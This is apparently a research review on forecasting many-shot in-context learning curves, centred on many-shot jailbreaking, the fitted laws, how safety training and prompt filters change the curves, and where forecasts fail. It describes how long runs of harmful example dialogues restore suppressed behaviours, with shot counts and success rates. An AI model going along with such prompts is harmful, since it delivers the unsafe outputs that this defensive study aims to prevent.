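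A forecast needs an interval as well as a single value. Points from the same prompt are not independent, so the researchers should resample whole prompts and repeat the fit each time. The resulting interval accounts for scatter in the data but not for the possibility that the formula is wrong. Canale proved that if the true relation is a sum of several rising power laws, a single power law fitted to small models will underestimate how steeply it rises at large sizes. More data from small models would narrow the interval without correcting the error. As a precaution, the researchers can publish the forecasts of all the laws that fit the short prompts about equally well. If those forecasts range from 10% to 60% at 256 shots, they should report that whole range, even if each law's own interval is narrow.

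## Could averaging over prompts create the power law?

Under the Bayesian law, a model that has recognised its task approaches its ceiling exponentially. Measured averages often approach their limit much more slowly, as a power law would. The two can be consistent because researchers average over many prompts, and an average of exponential curves need not be exponential.

### From exponentials to a power law

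Suppose the part of a prompt's NLL above the floor starts at C and falls as C e^(-λn), where λ is the prompt's learning rate. Well past the crossover, the Bayesian law implies λ = κ ln(P+/P-), which is about 0.22 in the film-review example. Prompts whose examples carry more or less evidence would have different rates.

Now let the rates follow a gamma distribution, a standard family for positive quantities:

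p(λ) = (n_c^α / Γ(α)) λ^(α-1) e^(-n_c λ)

The constants α and n_c set its shape and scale, and the factor in front makes the probabilities add up to 1. Averaging e^(-λn) over all prompts gives

∫ e^(-λn) p(λ) dλ = (n_c^α / Γ(α)) ∫ λ^(α-1) e^(-(n_c+n)λ) dλ

The integral on the right equals Γ(α) / (n_c + n)^α, so

average = (n_c / (n_c + n))^α = (1 + n/n_c)^(-α)

Multiplying this average by C and adding F gives exactly the bounded power law of Anil and colleagues. The exponent α describes the mix of prompts. The density of rates near zero is proportional to λ^(α-1), so a smaller α means more very slow prompts and a flatter average. With α = 0.5 and n_c = 4, about 22% of prompts have a rate below 0.01 and need at least 69 shots to halve their remaining error.

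A few rates can imitate a power law over a limited range. For example, among 31 prompts, 16 could have a rate of 0.8, 8 a rate of 0.2, 4 a rate of 0.05, 2 a rate of 0.0125 and 1 a rate of 0.003125. Each group has half as many prompts as the previous group and a quarter of its rate. The table shows how much of the initial error remains.

| Shots | Rate 0.8 | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.003125 | Average of all 31 |
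|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 95% | 99.7% | 66% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 82% | 98.8% | 34% |
| 16 | 0.0003% | 45% | 95% | 15% |
| 64 | practically 0 | 4.1% | 82% | 6.1% |
| 256 | practically 0 | 0.0003% | 45% | 1.7% |
| 1,024 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 4.1% | 0.13% |

Up to 64 shots, successive fourfold increases in the number of shots divide the average by 2.0, 2.2 and 2.5, close to the constant factor of 2 for a power law with an exponent of 0.5. The next two increases divide it by 3.5 and 13, because the fast prompts now add almost nothing to the average and the slowest one falls exponentially. A power law that continued forever would need infinitely many prompts, each slower than the last.

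The derivation is a mathematical identity, so it shows only that averaging could produce the measured curves. Anil et al., Arora et al. and Bigelow et al. all fitted their formulas to averages, and no published study seems to have tested this explanation on many-shot curves.

The assumption that each prompt's curve is exponential from the start is also doubtful for suppressed behaviours. When a behaviour has a very low prior, its NLL barely changes over the first shots. But averaging such curves can still produce a power law. If each prompt's NLL stays near C until the crossover and then drops quickly to zero, the average is roughly C times the share of prompts that have not yet crossed over. If that share falls as a power of n, so does the average.

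The evidence discount in the belief-updating model may also come from averaging over prompts. Suppose each shot in a prompt added the same amount to the log odds, but that amount differed between prompts. The prompts with small increments would slow the rise in the average probability, and a single curve fitted to that average could need a positive d even though later shots counted as much as earlier ones in every prompt.

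### Repeated attempts at the same problem

There is good evidence for this kind of averaging in a related case. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied models that make k independent attempts at a problem and succeed if any attempt does. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. Yet earlier studies of mathematics problems and jailbreaking had found that the negative log of the average success rate falls as a power of k.

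The hardest cases again explain the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b-1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. For example, if p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so it takes 99 attempts to reach 1%, whereas the failure rate on a single problem with p = 0.5 falls below 1% after seven attempts.

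The data fit this account. On 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, success on each item improved exponentially, and for most models, enough items had very low success rates to make the average follow a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every harmful request succeeded at least once within the sampling budget, so there was no group of extremely hard requests, and the average improved faster than any power law.

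Knowing the distribution also helps with forecasting. On artificial data with a known exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent from the distribution of single-attempt success rates. Their relative error was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the average curve.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) found that the exponent for repeated jailbreaking attempts drifts as the hardest prompts come to dominate. Improvement later becomes exponential, which is consistent with the prompt set being finite.

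Repeated attempts are an imperfect analogy for shots. Attempts are independent, so basic probability implies exponential improvement on each problem. Shots accumulate in one prompt, so the NLL for a single question need not fall exponentially. A smooth average doesn't prove that it does, because in *EdgeBench* averaging over more tasks made the fits steadily more precise even though single tasks showed long plateaus and sudden jumps.

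### Learning curves in people

Psychologists faced this question long before language models, because average human performance also seems to improve as a power of practice. *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting* (2011) proved mathematically that averaging over other kinds of curves can create power laws, as simulations had already suggested.

Data on individual learners are mixed. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* describes an analysis by Heathcote and colleagues of 475 people in 24 experiments on learning a skill. An exponential curve fitted better in more than 80% of individual cases, but averaging favoured the power law. The paper's own data on the sense of balance showed the same effect. For individuals, the power law's error was on average 31% larger than the exponential's, but the difference was negligible when the researchers fitted one curve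 to everyone's data.

Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 curves with 500 measurements each, from four cognitive tasks. Several power laws joined end to end described these curves better than a single one, even after allowing for the extra parameters. Performance typically dipped briefly at a join and then surpassed its earlier level. Averaging can therefore hide abrupt changes as well as exponentials, so a power law in a model's average curve does not imply that its individual curves are exponential.

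### Power laws in the text itself

The main rival explanation is that models learn the power law from their training text. Earlier text helps predict later text, and models learn to use it when they are trained to predict the next token. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* fitted the decline in uncertainty about the next token as context grows, and found exponents of 0.325 for machine-written short stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. At those rates, doubling the context removes only 17% to 20% of the uncertainty above its limit.

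Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, derived such a law from an assumption about scale. Suppose that multiplying all distances in a text by the same factor changes the value of extra context only by a constant factor. Gains must also add up, so extending the context from c1 to c2 and then to c3 has to help as much as going straight from c1 to c3. Together, these conditions leave only one form for a gain that shrinks with distance:

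gain(c1, c2) = K (c1^(-η) − c2^(-η))

The gain from doubling the context is then proportional to c^(-η). Lufkin and colleagues measured this with four language models on 500 historical books and 500 scientific documents, and found η between 0.27 and 0.38. Each doubling therefore helped about 80% as much as the one before. When they shuffled chunks of the earlier text but left the nearest chunk in place, the earlier text helped prediction less, so its order matters as well as its vocabulary.

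Computer code and formal proofs did not follow a power law. In code, the gain from doubling the context stayed flat up to about a thousand bytes, and in proofs it peaked at a few hundred bytes and then declined. The same models produced both kinds of curve, which is good evidence that the shape depends on the text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) also found differences between genres. The loss kept falling up to about 10,000 characters in general web text, but seemed to level off in poems.

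Theorists have proposed several reasons why language might have this structure. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, reproduces the dependence on context length with randomly generated grammars, under some modelling assumptions. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) connects this dependence to word frequencies and vocabulary growth, but does not explain why uncertainty in language follows a power law. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that estimates of uncertainty converge extremely slowly, so the power law may not be exact and the observed scaling could be an effect of finite text length.

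The averaging problem also affects text statistics, because the smooth law for text is an average over very different tokens and documents. Scheibner and colleagues found that as the context gets longer, a growing share of tokens becomes almost perfectly predictable, while uncertainty about the others declines slowly. The two changes contributed about equally to the fall in average uncertainty. Lufkin and colleagues report that differences between documents are many times larger than the effect of context on any one passage, and they make claims only about a whole body of text, not single documents.

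It is also unclear how the explanation applies to shots. Independently drawn examples have no plot or argument connecting them, so a model can learn only what they have in common. The structure of ordinary text could still matter indirectly, by training the model to detect patterns over long distances. The network's design could matter too, since a toy model of attention also yields a power law.

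### A power law within one prompt

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two causes of power laws in text, the nested structure of grammar and uncertainty about which of many possible sources produced the text. The second applies directly to shots.

In one experiment, the researchers trained small transformers on sequences of coin flips. Each sequence came from one of N coins, with biases evenly spaced between 0 and 100%. They then tested the networks on a fair coin. With three coins in the training data, the excess loss eventually fell exponentially, but with many coins it fell much more slowly. They calculated that for very large N, the average excess loss over all coins after n flips approaches 1/(2n), so doubling the number of flips halves it.

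Their formula for the fair coin alone also gives an excess of about 1/(2n) when n is large, so the power law in this average does not depend on mixing fast and slow coins. A wide range of possible tasks can therefore produce a power law even for a single kind of prompt, as in the earlier example of a coin that could have any bias.

The exponent of 1 is much larger than the 0.27 to 0.38 that Lufkin and colleagues measured for text. They cite earlier theory by Bialek and colleagues, which shows that a source with a finite number of unknown quantities can't produce such slow, sustained gains, so text must keep revealing new structure. If individual shot curves also had exponents well below 1, a simple model of learning one hidden number would not explain them.

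### What an average can't forecast

If averaging creates the power law, the fitted curve may match the average but none of the individual prompts. In the table above, the average remaining error at 256 shots is 1.7%, but 28 of the 31 prompts have almost no error left, two have 4.1% and one has 45%.

The fast prompts matter more for safety. Suppose the error measures how far an unwanted behaviour still is from its maximum. After four shots, 16 of the 31 prompts have only 4.1% of their error left. The average takes about 100 shots to reach that level. A developer who relied on the average would greatly overestimate how many shots the most susceptible prompts need.

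The mix of prompts also affects comparisons between models. Adding harder questions to a test set could lower the fitted exponent without any change in the model, so exponents from different test sets may be weak evidence of which model learns faster. A forecast for the average is still useful if future prompts come from the same mix, but a developer can't assume that users' prompts will.

### The data that would decide

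To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to follow individual questions as n grows. The single-pass method of Anil and colleagues isn't enough, because each point on the curve comes from a different question. For each of several hundred questions, researchers would have to keep the final question fixed and measure the NLL of its answer at many prompt lengths. They would also need to repeat this with several independent draws of examples, so that they don't mistake a lucky draw for an easy question.

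The answers should be single tokens. A model may learn the format of a longer answer quickly and its content slowly, and the sum of exponentials with different rates could look like a power law even within one prompt. The prompts should also be long enough to show each question's floor, because the wrong floor can make an exponential look like a power law or a power law look like an exponential.

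After the floor is subtracted, an exponential decline gives a straight line when ln NLL is plotted against n, while a power law gives one only when ln NLL is plotted against ln n. If most individual curves are exponential, the distribution of their rates should predict the average curve's exponent, α, without another fit. For example, if α = 0.5, the share of prompts with rates below a small threshold should halve each time the threshold is divided by four.

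Another test would be to sort the questions into groups with similar rates using short prompts, then measure each group on much longer prompts. The power law should largely disappear within each group if it comes from mixing, but remain if it comes from the structure of text or a wide range of possible tasks.

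## What does safety training change about the curve?

Safety training adjusts a model's weights to make harmful behaviour less likely. It can make the behaviour rarer at the start of the in-context learning curve (a higher intercept C in the power law), make examples bring it back more slowly (a smaller exponent α), or limit how common it eventually becomes (a higher floor F).

The vertical axis shows NLL, so a higher intercept is safer because it means the behaviour starts out less likely. This is easy to get backwards. One figure caption in the study by Anil and colleagues describes training as lowering the intercept, while the text correctly states that training raises it.

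A higher intercept only increases the prompt length needed to bring the behaviour back. If the exponent α is positive and the floor is low enough, a long enough prompt can still raise the behaviour's probability to any target. Anil and colleagues therefore argue that a lasting defence has to bring the exponent close to zero or raise the floor.

### Ordinary and targeted training

Anil and colleagues measured the curves at several stages of the usual training that turns a language model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept without reducing the exponent. Reinforcement learning can also change how extreme a model's probabilities are in general, but the researchers concluded from further experiments that this was not the main reason the intercept rose.

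The researchers then trained models directly against many-shot jailbreaking. In the supervised version, the model learned to give harmless answers after prompts with up to 10 harmful examples, and they tested it with up to 30. The intercept rose during training, but the exponent hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on prompts of up to 10 shots, with a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family, had the same result. The floor did not shift significantly either.

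The same models also received prompts full of harmless examples. After enough training, the models already gave harmless answers without examples, so adding examples no longer made those answers more likely, and the exponent fell to about zero. Training therefore flattened the curve for the behaviour it taught, but not for the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

Reinforcement learning also raised the NLL of the harmless answers. Anil and colleagues think this is because the trained model's own answers had come to differ from those in the test set. If so, part of the rise for harmful answers may also come from changes in wording, rather than from the model becoming less likely to comply. The NLLs for insults were roughly 100 to 160 during reinforcement learning. An increase of 10 looks small on that scale, but it makes the exact answer 22,000 times less likely. As in the formatting experiment,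 a moderate change in the exponent could also be hard to see over such a narrow range.

The main conclusion does not depend on these fits. After ordinary safety training, the finished Claude 2.0 still complied with most of the requests involving deception when given 205 shots.

### Lower priors

The Bayesian law separates a task's prior, ρ, from the model's ability to perform the task, P+. This let Arora and colleagues ask whether fine-tuning removes a model's knowledge of a task or only makes the model less likely to use it.

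The researchers fine-tuned their small networks on just one of the five artificial tasks. The fitted prior shifted abruptly to that task once fine-tuning passed a threshold, which was higher for larger networks. Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the priors a great deal but left the networks' knowledge of the tasks mostly intact. Larger amounts also damaged their knowledge of the other four tasks.

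A second experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. DPO damaged knowledge of all five tasks, including the favoured one. This can happen because DPO rewards increasing the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, even if both fall. If the preferred answer falls from 50% to 40% and the rejected one from 50% to 1%, the ratio between them rises from 1 to 40. All the laws fitted worse as DPO continued, so the fitted numbers are less reliable for DPO than for supervised fine-tuning.

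Arora and colleagues also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Instruct version, which Meta had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Instruct had lower fitted priors for harmful requests and for the three harmful personas, but with enough shots, the posteriors of both versions levelled off near their maximum. They took this as further evidence that such training changes the model's prior but not its knowledge.

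The posteriors are weak evidence that the knowledge survived, because the formula takes them towards 100% from any prior above zero, as long as P+ is larger than P-. A proper check requires comparing P+ and the efficiency κ between the base model and Instruct. The measured probabilities suggest that something besides the prior may have changed, since Instruct generally learned better from examples than the base model, except on the harmful requests. None of the laws fitted those requests well, so the personas, with their one-word answers, are the better test.

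Bigelow and colleagues found similar evidence in their persona experiments. They included moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning as examples of attitudes that safety training suppresses, and both became common again within 128 shots. But all their main models had already had safety training, so the experiments don't show how much it changed the curve.

### How much protection a lower prior buys

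Suppose training makes a behaviour ten times less likely at the start, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. In the earlier Bayesian example, this moves the crossover point from 31 shots to 42. In the belief-updating model with γ = 1 and d = 0.5, it moves from 48 shots to 85. Under a power law with α = 0.2 and no floor, raising C by 20% multiplies the number of shots needed to reach any target by 1.2^5, or about 2.5.

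The formulas are more alike than these numbers suggest. If p is the starting probability of a rare behaviour and L = ln(1/p), the number of shots needed to make it as likely as not is roughly

Bayesian law: n = L / (κ ln(P+/P-))

belief-updating model: n = (L / γ)^(1/(1-d))

power law without a floor: n = (L / 0.69)^(1/α)

For the power law, p is the probability at one shot. The value of n is proportional to L for the Bayesian law, L² for the belief-updating model with d = 0.5, and L⁵ for the power law with α = 0.2. The table shows how many times more shots the behaviour needs than it would if it started at 1 in 1,000.

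| Starting probability | Bayesian law | Belief-updating, d = 0.5 | Power law, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 13 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 32 |

The differences depend as much on the constants as on which law is used. For example, a power law with α = 0.5 gives the same multiples as the belief-updating model with d = 0.5.

The choice of law therefore matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough. Anil and colleagues suggest that a higher intercept might be sufficient for a model that accepts only prompts of limited length. With a limit of 1,000 shots and the constants used above, the power law predicts that the behaviour will stay below 50% if its starting probability is about 6%. The belief-updating model requires a starting probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, and the Bayesian law requires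 one of about 10^(-95), which is too low for any training to plausibly achieve or any test to confirm. Anil and colleagues add that other jailbreaking methods can lower the intercept again, so a margin that looks adequate for many-shot prompts alone may be too small.

Tests without examples can't show which law is right, and they may not even show that the prior has changed. In the film-review example, the ordinary task already gives the swapped label a 10% chance. Cutting the prior of the swapped task from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 lowers the label's probability at zero shots only from 10.08% to 10.01%, but it moves the crossover by about ten shots. So lowering the prior in the Bayesian law is not equivalent to raising the intercept in the power law.

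The two laws also make different predictions for long prompts. If training only raises C, and there is no floor, the trained model's NLL stays higher by the same factor at every number of shots. If training only lowers the prior, the two curves meet once both models have recognised the task. In the film-review example, the NLLs are 0.122 and 0.107 at 60 shots, and practically equal at 80. Researchers could check this by measuring the NLL of one-word answers before and after training, but Anil and colleagues' training experiments used long answers, where differences in wording obscure the comparison.

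### Can training make examples more persuasive?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, 2023) proved a general result about low priors before anyone had measured these curves. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part with weight w and a well-behaved part with weight 1 − w, and the prompt updates these weights by Bayes' rule. They also assume that the two parts remain distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence typical of the bad part raises that part's log odds by more than a fixed amount β on average.

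Under these assumptions, for any w above zero, some prompt will make the model behave almost exactly like the bad part. The required prompt length grows roughly as ln(1/w)/β, as in the Bayesian law. Training that reduces a behaviour without eliminating it therefore doesn't protect against sufficiently long prompts. Bigelow and colleagues' evidence discount violates the assumption of a fixed β, but the behaviour still returns with a longer prompt as long as d is below 1.

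Wolf and colleagues also found preliminary signs, in models from the LLaMA family, that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes the two parts easier to distinguish. That would counteract the lower prior, because a model that separates polite answers from insulting ones more sharply may need fewer examples to recognise which kind the prompt contains. In the film-review example, a one-third increase in the evidence per shot would cancel the benefit of a tenfold lower prior. With a larger increase, the trained model would need fewer shots than the untrained one to switch behaviour. Wolf and colleagues left this for future work, and the constant exponents that Anil and colleagues report give no sign of such an increase.

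### An attempt to flatten the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result with targeted training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations. Some contained many examples of harmful or insulting answers but ended with a proper one, and the rest were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence tasks. They measured the curves on four test sets and had two other language models judge the answers to the longest prompts. These prompts held 48 shots, or 28 for the third set of harmful requests. The table gives the verdicts of one judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The slope is for NLL per token on logarithmic axes, so a negative value means that more examples still make the bad answers more likely.

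| Test set | Slope after training | Appropriate answers before | Appropriate answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as in training | −0.011 | 56% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second source | +0.010 | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, third source | +0.002 | 79% | 96% |
| Insults | +0.001 | 4% | 100% |

Before training, all four slopes were negative and significantly steeper. The slope for insults was −0.013. Training therefore changed the slopes as well as raising the starting point, and it also worked on two sources of harmful requests that were not in the training data. For the second source, extra examples of bad behaviour made bad answers less likely after training. Neither a power law with a positive exponent nor a Bayesian law in which each example favours the bad behaviour can produce this curve. The model may have learned to treat a long run of bad examples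 as a reason to refuse.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier study. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts of up to 10 shots and tested on prompts up to three times as long. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on 8 to 49 shots for harmful requests and 8 to 65 for insults, so their longest tests fell within the training range. The curve might start to fall again at lengths the training did not cover. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge this possibility but think training on longer prompts might solve the problem. Their straight-line fits also have no floor, so we can't tell whether training reduced the exponent or raised the floor, though either would be good for safety.

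On the first set of harmful requests, the slope remained negative. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that jailbreaks would resume at an NLL per token of about 1, and that the trained model would reach that level at around 256 shots, which is four times as much text as their setup allowed. The estimate is rough because the slope is shallow. The reported uncertainty in the slope alone gives a range of about 240 to 480 shots, and the threshold of 1 comes from the model before training.

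### What the training cost

Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether the training had damaged other in-context learning. The model had to infer from up to 64 examples that it should label digits as odd or even, and the fine-tuned model did as well as the original. It also kept its score on a standard test of conversation and refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

In long, harmless conversations, judges who saw the two models' answers side by side preferred the original model's. When the answers were judged individually, one judge rated 88% of the fine-tuned model's answers appropriate, compared with 93% of the original's. The other judge rated 69% and 78% appropriate. These differences were not statistically significant. The odd-or-even task is also a narrow test of in-context learning, especially as the training data included number sequences to preserve that ability. It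 doesn't show whether the model would still follow examples of an unusual but harmless style or role.

Another version of the training also taught the model to predict some of the bad answers inside the prompts, in the hope that it would learn to distinguish them from its own. This version flattened the slopes even more, but Ackerman and Panickssery abandoned it because the model might have learned the bad behaviour itself. They also tried activation steering, with vectors meant to help the model tell the user's text from its own. The steering either had too little effect or disrupted ordinary in-context learning along with the jailbreaks.

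### Defences that leave the weights alone

Some defences change the prompt instead of the model. Ackerman and Panickssery tested a filter that removes the markers of a genuine conversation from the user's text. The filter alone raised the share of appropriate answers to 99% or more on all three sets of harmful requests at the longest prompts. On the insults, the share was only 27% according to one judge and 46% according to the other. Combining the filter with training raised that share to at least 98%.

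Anil and colleagues compared two other methods on requests involving deception, using prompts with 205 shots. Placing examples of refusals before the prompt reduced the success rate only from 61% to 54%. Adding warnings before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%, but the researchers had not tested whether the warnings made the model less useful.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the internal activations for a fixed harmful request moved steadily towards those for harmless requests as the prompt grew from 1 to 16 shots. This happened in safety-trained versions of Llama and Qwen, so their training had not stopped the effect of the examples from accumulating. The paper's defence adds a single fixed example of a refusal at the end of the prompt. It substantially reduced the success of jailbreaks on open and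 commercial models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

If every example counted equally, one refusal would cancel only about one harmful example. Chen and colleagues propose that a refusal has a much larger effect because safety training has taught the model to respond to many different harmful requests in the same way. The refusal's position may matter too, since refusals at the start of the prompt had little effect in the earlier study. None of the three laws has a term for an example's position, so a curve fitted without the defence can't predict how well the defence will work.

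## When do the forecasts fail?

A forecast from a fitted curve can fail even if the formula is good, because it also depends on assumptions about the task, the examples and the model. Researchers have measured cases where these assumptions are false. An extra term in the formula would help in some of these cases, but in others the problem is what the experimenters chose to measure.

### Scores that stall or fall

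All three laws assume that each additional example of a behaviour makes that behaviour more likely. Early work on long prompts supported this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, credit Agarwal and colleagues, among others, with showing in 2024 that prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples can perform substantially better than those with a few.

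Their own results were mixed. The table shows how Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, scored with 128 and with 1,024 randomly chosen examples. The prompt lengths are estimates based on the average length of an example.

| Task | Tokens in 1,024 examples | Score at 128 shots | Score at 1,024 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 44,000 | 61.6% | 55.1% |
| HellaSwag (choose the likeliest continuation) | 81,000 | 86.6% | 77.6% |
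| SMCalFlow (turn a request into a program) | 55,000 | 38.2% | 52.7% |
| Break (split a question into steps) | 63,000 | 36.7% | 42.1% |

Both declines are several times larger than the variation between random draws of examples. Prompt length alone can't explain them, because scores rose on SMCalFlow and Break, whose prompts were longer than MNLI's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that open-ended tasks benefit more because their longer answers contain more to learn from, which may explain the gains but not the declines.

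Of all the models tested, Qwen2.5-7B had the highest MNLI score at 4 shots and the lowest at 128. It scored exactly 31.88% with five of the seven methods of choosing examples, and 31.94% with the other two. MNLI has three labels, so a model that always gives the same answer scores about a third. The model had probably stopped distinguishing between the questions. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a peculiarity of one model on one task.

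Other studies found the peak at different numbers of examples. In *AdapShot* (2026), the same 7B model reached 78% on QNLI, a related task, at 256 examples and then gradually declined. Llama-3.1-8B stayed between 50% and 60% on a third task regardless of the number of examples. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that every model tested improved, peaked and then declined, with a sharp drop beyond 900 examples. According to *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), even good examples can eventually push performance below that of a prompt with no examples.

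Sometimes accuracy merely stops rising as examples are added. In *MachineLearningLM* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models predicted labels for rows of a table from labelled rows in the prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini had an accuracy of 57.0% with 8 labelled rows, 59.6% with 64, 58.4% with 128 and 58.8% with 512. The added rows contained useful information, because a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, improved from 59.1% to 77.7% over the same range. Since o3-mini failed to use that information, a forecast based on how much the examples reveal about the task would have been far too high.

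A second term that grows with n can describe a decline. For example, the belief-updating model with invented constants and one extra term could be

log odds = −1 + 0.3 √n − 0.01 n

The probability of a correct answer starts at 27%, peaks at 78% at 225 shots and falls to 16% at 1,024. Without the last term, it would be above 99.9% at 1,024 shots. Up to 16 shots, the curves with and without the term are never more than four percentage points apart, so the term would be hard to detect from short prompts. It helps fit a complete curve, but it can't forecast the decline from measurements taken before the decline begins.

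Qwen2.5-72B has a context window of 128,000 tokens, but its MNLI score had fallen by the time the examples filled about a third of it. Discarding the last 10% of the window, as Arora and colleagues did, would not have been enough to exclude this decline. The context-aware scaling law described earlier would not capture it either, because its penalty applies only once the prompt exceeds the context limit.

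### What a falling NLL leaves out

Researchers fit most of these laws to the NLL or to the probability of a specified answer, but users care about whether the model's answers are right, or whether it misbehaves. The NLL can improve while accuracy gets worse. Suppose a test has ten questions with two possible answers each:

| | Probability of the right answer | Accuracy | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
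| Few shots | 55% on eight questions, 5% on two | 80% | 1.08 |
| Many shots | 95% on six questions, 45% on four | 60% | 0.35 |

The average NLL falls by two thirds because the model is no longer confidently wrong about anything. For accuracy, a question counts as correct only if the right answer gets more than half the probability, and on two more questions than before, the right answer now gets slightly less than half.

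Longer answers create another gap between NLL and accuracy. The NLL of a specified solution is calculated with the correct earlier tokens given, but a model writing its own solution has to continue from any mistakes it makes. It can also write a correct result in a form that the marking program doesn't accept. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) compared prompts with 8 and several hundred examples on three reasoning benchmarks. With the longer prompts, one score fell from 86.3 to 82.3 and the other two changed by less than a point. The longer prompts also led to more formatting errors, so at least part of the drop may not have come from worse reasoning.

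When a model reasons before it answers, even the probability of a one-word answer is hard to obtain, because it is a sum over every chain of reasoning the model might write first. A single pass through the network covers only one of those chains.

The problem is milder in the jailbreaking data. From one shot to eight, Claude 2.0 complied with less than 1% of requests in the discrimination category, while the NLL curves that Anil and colleagues measured were already falling. Compliance reached 33% at 64 shots, a level that the falling NLL did not predict.

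The problem is the quantity the curve predicts, so adding another term in n won't fix it. With one-word answers, researchers can save the probability for each question and calculate both accuracy and NLL from the same run. With long answers, they could measure both at a few prompt lengths and fit a second curve that converts one into the other. That conversion may change as the prompt grows, as it does in the ten-question example, so it needs its own test on longer prompts.

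### Which examples, and in what order

The formulas include the number of examples but not their content. Anil and colleagues tested what happens when the examples and the final request involve different categories of harm. Examples from a single other category had little effect, but a varied mix from other categories restored the original success rate in the main test. In most categories, mixed examples were less effective than matching ones, though their effect still grew steadily with the number of examples.

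Bayes' rule offers a possible explanation. Suppose the model assigns probabilities to three hypotheses about the assistant in the prompt: it behaves well, it behaves badly on one topic, or it behaves badly on every topic. Bad answers on one topic count against the first hypothesis, but if they are equally likely under the other two, they leave the ratio between those two probabilities unchanged. With priors of 1 in 1,000 for the narrow hypothesis and 1 in 100,000 for the general one, the probability of bad behaviour on a new topic can't exceed about 1%, however many of these answers the prompt contains. Bad answers on several topics contradict the narrow hypothesis, so they remove this limit.

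Under these assumptions, a curve measured on the original topic would approach 100% and would not reveal the 1% ceiling on other topics. Researchers could fix the Bayesian law, which covers one behaviour and one alternative, by adding the third hypothesis, but they would need data from several topics to estimate its prior.

The choice of examples matters within a topic too. A method by Zhang and colleagues selects examples whose combined effect on a small model in training resembles that of the full training data. With 128 examples chosen this way, Qwen2.5-72B scored 77.3% on MNLI, compared with 61.6% for random examples. On a task that turns requests into structured commands, however, one method's 128 examples produced a score of 5.2%, while random ones produced 45.3%. A law whose only input is n, the number of examples, gives the same forecast for selected and random examples.

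The effect of selection seems to fade in longer prompts. On MNLI, the better method's advantage fell from 15.7 percentage points to 3.9 at 1,024 examples. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in two Gemini models with up to 200 examples. When the researchers chose the examples most similar to each question, the early ones helped most and later ones added little, so randomly chosen examples gradually caught up on three of the four data sets.

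Forecasters have to fit the curve to short prompts, where the selection of examples matters most. Selection can also distort the fitted constants. If the most relevant examples come first, later shots carry less evidence. Fitting the belief-updating model would then give a larger evidence discount, d, even though the increase comes from how the experimenter picked the examples and not from the language model.

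Researchers agree less about whether the order of examples matters. Golchin and colleagues did not test it, because earlier work had found its effect negligible in long prompts. Chung and colleagues found that reordering examples raised accuracy on a mathematics task by up to five points. They also found that choosing examples by similarity fails for reasoning tasks, and they argue that examples for these tasks should form a smooth learning sequence instead. The earlier finding may therefore hold for classification but not for tasks in which the model has to learn a procedure.

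An extra term could account for the choice of examples. Bayes' rule doesn't require them to be identical, and its general form for two hypotheses is

log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ ln [P+(example i) / P-(example i)]

The Bayesian law replaces this sum with n equal contributions. To restore the sum, researchers would have to estimate how much evidence each example carries, perhaps by testing it in short prompts. This repair still couldn't capture the effects of order, because a sum is the same in any order. A formula that captured them would have to give up exchangeability, the property that connects these laws to Bayesian inference.

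### After further training

In the small networks of Arora and colleagues, all four laws described the learning curves less well after further training. The researchers had fitted the laws again to the new curves, so old constants were not the cause. This is a reason not to measure a curve once and reuse it for later versions of the same model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised the errors more than supervised fine-tuning did, even though the largest DPO data set was a tenth of the size of the largest one for fine-tuning.

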